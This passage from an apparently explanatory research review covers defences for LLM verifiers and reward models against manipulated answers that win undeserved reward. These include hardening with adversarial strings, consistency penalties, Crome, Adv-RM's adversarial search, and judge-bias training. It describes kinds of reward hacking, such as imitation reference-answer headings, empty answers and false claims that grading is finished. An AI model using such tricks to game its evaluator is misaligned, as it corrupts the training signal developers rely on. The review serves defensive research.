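Li, Wu and Liu also used their strings for training. For each verifier they wrote 10,000 examples, half labelled YES and half NO. The YES examples contain the reference answer after a short informal lead-in of the kind a policy might write. The NO examples are split almost equally between strings on their own, ordinary wrong answers, and strings inside a sentence that looks like the end of a solution. They then trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. Training took 10 minutes for Multi-sub and 24 minutes for Omni-Judge on one GPU, so computing time is a weak reason to skip this kind of training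 once someone has found the strings.

To test whether the protection carried over to strings from other model families, they split the strings by the model family that produced them. Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama, was trained on 265 strings from Llama models and tested on 572 from Qwen and Gemma models. The two Qwen-based verifiers were trained on Qwen strings and tested on strings from Llama and Gemma.

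Strings for the training examples were chosen either by naive sampling, which gives every string the same chance, or by balanced sampling, which first picks one of nine kinds of manipulation at random and then a string of that kind. The table gives false positive rates on held-out strings.

| Verifier | Before hardening | Naive sampling | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
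| Multi-sub | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Qwen3-30B went from accepting almost all adversarial answers to accepting almost none, including those from model families absent from its training. But it started as a general-purpose model, and the 10,000 examples also taught it to mark ordinary right and wrong answers. Some of its improvement may come from those ordinary examples, since Multi-sub became far more robust than its base model by training on ordinary examples alone. Training a version of Qwen3-30B without the manipulated examples would show how much they contributed.

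Li, Wu and Liu compare Multi-sub's hardened versions with Master-RM, which accepted held-out strings on 1.0% of the same questions. With 1,200 questions, 1.0% is 12 false positives and 0.5% is 6, a difference too small to rank the recipes.

### Why balance mattered for Omni-Judge

Naive sampling reduced Omni-Judge's false positive rate on its training strings from 99.1% to zero. The average rate on held-out strings rose slightly, but individual rates changed substantially in both directions.

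| Questions | Before hardening | Naive sampling | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| GSM8K | 62.3% | 40.3% | 7.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 34.0% | 71.7% | 17.0% |

On Multi-subject RLVR, 99% of the successes after naive hardening came from one kind of string, which imitates the heading that precedes the reference answer in the prompt. Only 2 of the 265 training strings were of this kind, while the two most common kinds accounted for 230.

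About 3,330 of the training examples contained a string. Under naive sampling, roughly 25 of these (3,330 × 2/265) would have contained an imitation heading, compared with about 370 (3,330/9) under balanced sampling. Both methods use the same strings, so the improvement came from how often each kind appeared in training.

The nine categories come from simple rules about what a string contains, such as a marker that separates chat turns. Two language models that saw only the categories' names and short definitions sorted the strings almost exactly as the rules did, so other people could probably reproduce the categories. It is less certain that the categories are right for another verifier, because Li, Wu and Liu wrote the rules after reading about 100 of the strings.

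Balancing over other groupings made Omni-Judge far worse than it was with no hardening. When an algorithm grouped the strings by which questions they worked on, the hardened Omni-Judge had a held-out false positive rate of 96.8%. Grouping them by similarity of wording gave a rate of 99.6%.

### More strings, worse results

Li, Wu and Liu then varied the number of different strings used to harden Omni-Judge, keeping the number of training examples the same. The smallest sets contained one string from each of the most common kinds. A separate version used the ten strings that had worked on the most questions.

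| Strings used for hardening | False positives, training strings | False positives, held-out strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, from different kinds | 0.0% | 1.25% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 0.1% | 3.99% | 100% |
| 20, from several kinds | 0.0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, from several kinds | 0.7% | 99.92% | 100% |
| The 10 most successful | 1.25% | 98.17% | 100% |
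| All 265, with balanced sampling | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |

The version trained on 50 strings accepted at least one held-out string on virtually every question. Its other two results look excellent, so a developer who checked only the training strings and the correct answers would not have noticed the problem. The version trained on the ten most successful strings would also have passed that check. Those ten strings were probably variants of the same few tricks, which is a reason to choose training examples for variety as well as for how well they fool the evaluator.

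Imbalance can't be the whole explanation for the failure with 50 strings. Li, Wu and Liu attribute the failure to it because 41 of the 50 strings, or 82%, came from just two kinds. But the two most common kinds make up 87% of the full collection of 265, and naive sampling from that collection gave a held-out rate of 32.3%, compared with 99.9% for the 50 strings.

Omni-Judge's failure with 50 strings may be partly due to chance. Each row comes from one training run with one random seed, so an unlucky run can't be distinguished from a bad recipe. When Li, Wu and Liu repeated the experiment on Multi-sub with 5, 10, 20 and 50 strings, the held-out rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0%. Several runs at each size on Omni-Judge would show whether 50 strings reliably cause the failure.

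The 3.99% is also probably better than the expected result of using ten strings. That version looks best because of its score on the held-out strings, and choosing a version by its test score tends to make it look better than it is. The 10.0% for balanced sampling from all 265 is a more cautious estimate, and both figures come from the same 1,200 questions.

In one row of the original comparison, Li, Wu and Liu report a held-out rate of 15.0% for Omni-Judge after hardening it on the ten contentless responses from Zhao and colleagues' test. They describe this as the Master-RM recipe, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept those ten responses out of training and used 20,000 different sentences. The 15.0% therefore doesn't show how Zhao and colleagues' recipe would have worked on Omni-Judge.

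### New strings and a search of the hardened verifiers

Li, Wu and Liu ran their program again with a different random seed, kept the 3,954 strings it had not found the first time, and tested them on 400 questions.

| Hardened verifier | First held-out set | 3,954 new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, naive sampling | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, balanced sampling | 10.0% | 12.25% |
| Multi-sub, naive sampling | 0.5% | 8.75% |
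| Qwen3-30B, naive sampling | 0.4% | 10.25% |

Balanced sampling kept its advantage on Omni-Judge. The two Qwen-based verifiers did much worse than in the first test, partly because a question counts as a failure if any string works, and this test used far more strings. Gupta and Joshi reasonably take these results as a sign that new manipulations still succeed after hardening.

The benefit of hardening is harder to judge because Li, Wu and Liu don't report how the original verifiers handled the new strings. It was almost certainly large for Qwen3-30B, which had accepted nearly everything in earlier tests. It is unclear for Multi-sub, which averaged about 6% on the original large set without hardening, so 8.75% on a different set doesn't show that hardening helped.

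The new strings were also only partly new. The same program found them using two of the same models, and more than 90% came from one Llama model. They test whether a verifier has memorised particular strings, but someone with a different idea might produce a kind of manipulation that neither search would find.

Li, Wu and Liu also searched for answers that would fool the hardened verifiers. None of 50 candidates fooled Omni-Judge and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B, while 18 of 685 got a YES from Multi-sub. Fifteen of those 18 inserted a false reference answer, and one was correct. The other two were genuine grading errors, one over a letter's case and the other over a wrong coefficient.

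The result for Omni-Judge is weak evidence. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%, and the same kind of search had found almost no successful attacks on Omni-Judge before hardening. The search also used text that each verifier was likely to produce, so it doesn't represent an attacker who adjusts an answer step by step in response to the verifier's scores.

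### Does hardening make an evaluator too strict?

Adding thousands of examples labelled NO could teach a verifier to reject correct answers. Master-RM 7B was 0.55 points less accurate than Multi-sub on VerifyBench and 1.9 points more accurate on VerifyBench-Hard. The published scores are consistent with tests of 2,000 and 1,000 items. At those sizes, the differences would be 11 and 19 verdicts, small enough to be chance. Agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for Master-RM 7B and 0.91 for Multi-sub.

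Accuracy combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so it could stay the same while the verifier became stricter. Li, Wu and Liu measured acceptances separately and found that Master-RM 7B accepted 99.75% of correct answers and Multi-sub 99.25%. These rates are reassuring, but the correct answers were the reference answers themselves, and an overly strict verifier would probably reject unfamiliar notation first. The hardened versions of Omni-Judge that accepted 100% of correct answers were given the same easy test, with answers in a format they had seen in training.

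The version of Omni-Judge trained to resist five adversarial strings rejected about one in six correct answers even on this test. It also had the lowest held-out false positive rate in the sweep, so a developer who tested only on manipulated answers would have chosen the one version that was clearly too strict.

Harder training examples can also raise ordinary accuracy. When developing CompassVerifier, Liu, Liu and colleagues compared versions trained with and without examples they had written from typical verifier errors. Adding these examples raised accuracy on their benchmark from 84.0% to 86.4%, and adding rewritten formulas as well raised it to 87.5%. Most of the examples were difficult borderline cases rather than attempts to win a high grade, and they came from the same collection of answers as the benchmark. The result shows that training on harder examples doesn't always lower accuracy,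 but not that adding manipulated answers would bring a similar gain.

A hardened verifier might also learn to output NO whenever an answer contains a suspicious string, without checking the answer any more carefully. To test this, Li, Wu and Liu gave the hardened Omni-Judge wrong answers without such strings. It accepted only 9 of 11,400 on MATH and 1 of 5,700 on Multi-subject RLVR.

They conclude that Omni-Judge had not learned the shortcut of rejecting any answer that contains a suspicious string. But it rarely accepted ordinary wrong answers before hardening either, so it could have passed this test while using the shortcut. A better test would add such strings to correct answers, which a verifier using the shortcut would reject. A policy trained with that verifier would lose rewards it deserved when its correct solutions happened to contain odd formatting.

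### Training a policy on a hardened evaluator

A low false positive rate on a fixed set of strings matters for reinforcement learning only if the rate stays low while a policy is trained to maximize reward. Li, Wu and Liu tested this by hardening Qwen3-30B with naive sampling and repeating the ten runs on each dataset with the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Each run lasted 500 steps and used 500 problems. They again counted a run as collapsed if it had at least 200 false positives.

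| Result | MATH, original | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Share of the policy's answers that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The means exaggerate the typical improvement because a few runs went very badly. On MATH, the median fell by 76% and the mean by 94%. The improvement is still too large to plausibly be due to chance. But ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 26%.

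The hardened evaluator also rejected most empty answers, which its training strings don't seem to have covered. The number of empty answers wrongly accepted fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets. Master-RM was similarly trained on sentences and also rejected blank responses. Both training sets include many answers that contain no result and are labeled NO, which may be enough to protect against empty answers, the simplest exploit.

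Even with fewer undeserved rewards, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average by the end of two of the ten hardened runs on MATH, compared with five of the original runs. When an evaluator gives empty answers no reward, a policy that solves few problems still gets little help in finding better answers.

The rise in correct answers is less certain than the fall in empty ones. Li, Wu and Liu counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it or if the numbers matched. The hardened runs on MATH produced longer answers, which are more likely to contain a short reference answer by chance. Li, Wu and Liu recommend treating these accuracy figures as evidence of only the direction of the change.

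The experiment covers only mathematics, one reinforcement learning algorithm and a very small policy. Li, Wu and Liu did not use the hardened evaluator to train their 7-billion-parameter policy. A stronger policy has less need to exploit the evaluator, but it can also write more convincing wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show which effect would matter more with a hardened evaluator.

These runs also provide no evidence for balanced sampling, since the hardened Qwen3-30B was trained with naive sampling. Li, Wu and Liu compared the two methods with Omni-Judge as the source of reward, but training did not collapse even with the original verifier, so neither kind of hardening had a collapse to prevent. The evidence for balanced sampling comes from the tests with fixed strings.

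Such experiments are rare. Gupta and Joshi count seven among the 58 studies in their survey that test a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Master-RM is not among them, although Zhao and colleagues built it after a training run collapsed. Repeating that run with Master-RM in place of the original evaluator would be the most direct test of whether training on 20,000 first sentences is enough to make it robust.

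## Can stability be part of the training objective?

A developer can train an evaluator to give stable scores as well as correct ones. Three methods from 2025 do this for reward models, either by changing the loss or by generating the most useful training pairs. All three made reward models more robust in their developers' own tests, but each depends on an assumption that can fail. There is little comparable work on evaluators that write out a verdict.

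### A penalty for inconsistent scores

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They started with answers that already had trusted scores and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each one. If r is the reward, s the trusted score, y the answer and y′ its paraphrase, the loss on one example is:

loss = (r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

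The first part is the error on the original answer. The second part is the consistency penalty, and its weight α was usually 10. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also tried plain data augmentation, which gives the paraphrase the same trusted score as the original:

loss = (r(y) − s)² + (r(y′) − s)²

Here are three invented models scoring an answer with a trusted score of 3, on a scale from 0 to 4:

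| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Loss with penalty | Loss with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.04 + 10.00 = 10.04 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 |

Model B has the lowest loss under both formulas, so training would favour a model like it. Model C gives every answer a 2, which makes it useless for grading, but its loss with the penalty is only a tenth of model A's. A heavy penalty can therefore give a model that ignores differences in quality a lower loss than one that is accurate but unstable.

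To test the method, Wu and colleagues altered the answer pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes added punctuation or typos, some paraphrased the text, and others applied only to code, mathematics or safety questions. Leading reward models lost accuracy after many of these changes. In one case, swapping how two mathematical answers formatted their results cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

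The next table compares two reward models trained on the same open-ended conversations, one standard and one with the penalty. The drops are in percentage points.

| RewardBench subset | Accuracy on original pairs, standard → penalty | Accuracy on altered pairs, standard → penalty | Drop, standard | Drop, augmentation | Drop, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
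| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on both chat subsets, but part of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Chat, this accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points by which the drop shrank. On Safety, the standard model was more accurate both before and after the changes, so it was the better evaluator despite its larger drop.

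Training on paraphrases also reduced the drop from other changes. With paraphrases left out of the test, the drop fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat, from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard, from 9.1 to 5.8 on Safety and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Oddly, the penalty did not always help with paraphrases themselves. The drop after paraphrasing barely changed on Chat Hard (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and rose slightly on Reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5).

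Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. The penalised model's picks won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's picks. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so it may share some preferences with the penalised model.

Wu and colleagues chose all 28 changes in advance. They expect that searching for changes that fool a particular model would do more damage, but they did not test the penalty against such a search.

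### Invariance and sensitivity

A good evaluator gives the same score when an answer changes in irrelevant ways and a different score when its quality changes, but the consistency penalty trains only the first behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as encouraging similar outputs for related inputs without labelled targets. Wu and colleagues' loss only partly fits this definition, because its accuracy term uses trusted scores.

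This invariance may explain why the penalised model is less accurate on the original pairs. But some of the lost accuracy may have depended on a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every preferred answer presents its result in one format and every rejected answer in another, so a model can score well by recognising the format. Wu and colleagues therefore consider accuracy on the altered pairs a better guide to quality.

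Evaluators can be too insensitive even without consistency training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote 493 pairs of responses, one meeting a stated criterion and the other violating it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged each response separately. It gave the better verdict to the response that met the criterion in 37.7% of pairs and to the one that violated it in 17.8%. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%.

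The penalty also assumes that a paraphrase has the same quality as the original. Wu and colleagues checked a small number by hand and acknowledge that the others might not be equivalent. A paraphrase of the right answer to the train problem might change "2 hours 35 minutes" to "about two and a half hours". The difference hardly matters in casual conversation, but a verifier should reject the second version if the question asks for an exact time. The penalty would train the verifier to treat both versions alike. A developer using the penalty to train a verifier would need to check that each paraphrase still matches the reference.

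### Training pairs for both properties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train for invariance and sensitivity together. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pair to ordinary preference data:

- **Causal pairs:** A language model identifies five qualities that matter, such as accuracy and completeness. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, and the label favours the better version.
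- **Neutral pairs:** Two existing answers appear under an unrelated question, with the label "tie". Neither answers the new question, so their differences in length or layout should not affect the score.

Ordinary and causal pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. For a neutral pair with a gap of d between the two rewards, the loss is:

tie loss = −½ × [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the rewards are equal. (The paper's combined formula gives this term the opposite sign, but its explanation makes clear that training should shrink the gap.)

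The earlier example of neat steps shows what the extra pairs add. As before, c stands for a correct result and s for neat steps. One invented reward model gives a reward of 6c, and another gives 2c + 4s.

| Pair | Loss using the result (6c) | Loss using mostly steps (2c + 4s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: right with steps, wrong without steps | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Causal: right with steps, wrong with the same steps | 0.002 | 0.13 |
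| Neutral: with steps, without steps, both off topic | 0.69 | 2.02 |

The ordinary pair gives no reason to prefer either model, but both added pairs increase the loss of the model that relies on steps.

Crome depends on a developer's list of the qualities that matter, and no causal pair will teach the model to notice a quality missing from that list. The developer doesn't have to list irrelevant features, because a neutral pair covers whatever differs between its two answers. But the model might learn to ignore layout only when an answer is off topic, and still reward it in relevant answers.

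Srivastava and colleagues trained on about 60,000 preference pairs, plus added pairs that made the dataset roughly 3.5 times as large. They compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, a 2024 method that adds answers borrowed from other questions. The original reWordBench data were not public, so the team rebuilt the test with 23 of the changes, and their figures aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues'. The results are averages over three training runs of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

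| Format | Training | New pairs from the training source | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers | Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| Compares two answers | RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Compares two answers | Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Scores each answer | Standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Scores each answer | RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
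| Scores each answer | Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

On reWordBench, Crome beat standard training by 12.7 points and RRM by 8.0 when the model compared answers. The gains were 8.3 and 4.1 points when the model scored each answer separately. Much of this is a general improvement, since Crome also beat standard training by more than 6 points on the unaltered RewardBench pairs. It did slightly worse than the other methods on new pairs from the training source, so a developer who chose a model by that test alone would have rejected the most robust one.

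The gains also depend on which language model rewrites the answers. Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments. When they used the open model Gemma-3-27B instead, the advantage over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2.

They also tried paraphrases with tie labels, but warn that rewriting an answer can change its content as well as its style. Their causal pairs have a similar problem, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Their mathematical analysis shows that extra irrelevant features add little error, but it assumes that changing a quality that matters leaves the irrelevant features unchanged. The neutral pairs are partly meant to compensate when that assumption fails.

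Crome slowed but didn't stop the rise in harmful answers from optimizing against the reward model. In a safety test, a chat model wrote several answers to each request and the reward model picked one. As the number of answers rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with standard training, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Added text can fool WildGuard, the classifier that labelled the answers, so the small difference between the methods is uncertain.

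*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) builds a similar separation into the model itself. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits the internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. An extra training term removes information about the reward from the other part. But the part that determines the reward learns to predict human preferences, so it could still encode length if people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers.

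### Searching for answers the model overrates

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, keep the usual Bradley–Terry loss and search for answers that the reward model overrates. The search approximates the worst-case loss, although it covers only the answers it can find. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Train an adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low.
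2. Keep the answers that the target scores above its average for ordinary answers to the same question, if the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary answer as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch, then repeat the search on it.

If r₁ is the target's score, r₂ the other model's score and T the target's average for ordinary answers, the adversarial policy receives:

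reward = r₁ − λ × r₂ if r₁ is above T, and r₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is large enough to make the second case always worse. Here are four invented answers with λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25:

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Adversarial policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.9 | −8.0 |
| Nonsense that only the target overrates | 0.8 | −1.5 | 15.8 |
| Nonsense that both models overrate | 1.2 | 1.1 | −9.8 |
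| Nonsense that neither overrates | −1.0 | −1.2 | −26.0 |

The policy therefore learns to write answers of the second kind. If the nonsense answer has a target score of 0.8 and an ordinary answer to the same question has a target score of 0.5, the new training pair has a loss of −ln σ(0.5 − 0.8), or about 0.85. Retraining lowers the loss by raising the ordinary answer's score relative to the nonsense answer's.

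The search worked well on three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the adversarial answer higher than the ordinary one while a separate judge preferred the ordinary one. Two language models and human raters served as judges, and the raters saw 50 pairs per method.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
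| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to human judgments, the two comparison attacks each succeeded at most 24% of the time. The successful answers included some that only repeated the question and others with nonsense in the middle of a long text. Llama 405B's result for the 70B model suggests that some of these answers fooled Llama 405B too, so it would have been a poor source of labels.

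Adv-RM takes its labels from disagreement between reward models, which is sometimes misleading. In a controlled experiment, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one for adversarial answers (−0.70). This is a good reason to keep only extreme cases. Even so, people did not confirm about a fifth of the successes claimed against Nemotron 340B, so training on such pairs without checking them would add some wrong or doubtful labels.

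The method also misses any answer that both models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The ensemble contains only two models, and in the controlled experiment both learned from the same data in different orders. If those data favoured long answers, both models would probably overrate length, and the search would not be rewarded for exploiting that shared error.

After two rounds of training, the search no longer found successful attacks. As with the hardened verifiers, this shows resistance to one kind of search, and another kind might still succeed. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made later policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to one another.

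Adv-RM mainly made reinforcement learning more stable. With real preference data, policies trained on its rewards kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on standard rewards. Training was also more stable than with RRM, a strong baseline. In the controlled experiment, peak policy quality rose only slightly. Ordinary accuracy didn't suffer, and the RewardBench score went from 83.3% to 84.0%.

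The whole process took 672 GPU-hours for models with 8 billion parameters, three times the 224 for standard reward and policy training. Training the final policy took 192 GPU-hours in both cases, so producing the reward model took 480 instead of 32, or 15 times as many.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar choice for language models in general. Adversarial training protects against the types of attack it uses. Penalties in the loss usually need less compute but may protect less against targeted attacks. Nobody has yet reported running Adv-RM's search against a model trained with Wu and colleagues' penalty or with Crome. Such a test would show how much protection these less compute-intensive methods give.

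### Evaluators that write a verdict

There is little published work on stability training for generative evaluators. A written verdict is harder to include in a penalty than a numerical reward, so developers mostly use preference training or reinforcement learning instead.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, train their evaluator for stability in two stages after ordinary fine-tuning. The evaluator first learns to prefer judgments that ignore the order, length and format of answers over judgments influenced by them. Then, in reinforcement learning, it receives a higher reward when its separate scores for two answers agree with its direct comparison of them. It would contradict itself, for example, if it scored the first answer 7 and the second 5 but chose the second in the comparison.

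The finished 8-billion-parameter evaluator was consistent in this sense 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for its base model. Leaving out the reinforcement learning stage lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 74.5%. The paper doesn't report that version's consistency, so it is unclear how much of the 4.9-point gain came from the consistency reward. The main experiments also don't test manipulated answers.

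Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to training against manipulation in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They measured how often a correct verdict became wrong after they introduced one of 12 known biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for a confident tone. The rate was 31.6% for JudgeLM-7B, 38.5% for Auto-J and 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025.

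Zhou and colleagues then created worse answers with these misleading features and trained evaluators to reject them, using reinforcement learning for generative evaluators and a contrastive loss for reward models. They report that this reduced bias while largely preserving general ability. Unlike Crome's neutral pairs, their method starts from a list of irrelevant features. The 12 biases on it don't include empty answers or false claims that the grading is finished, so an evaluator could learn to ignore everything on the list and still accept both.
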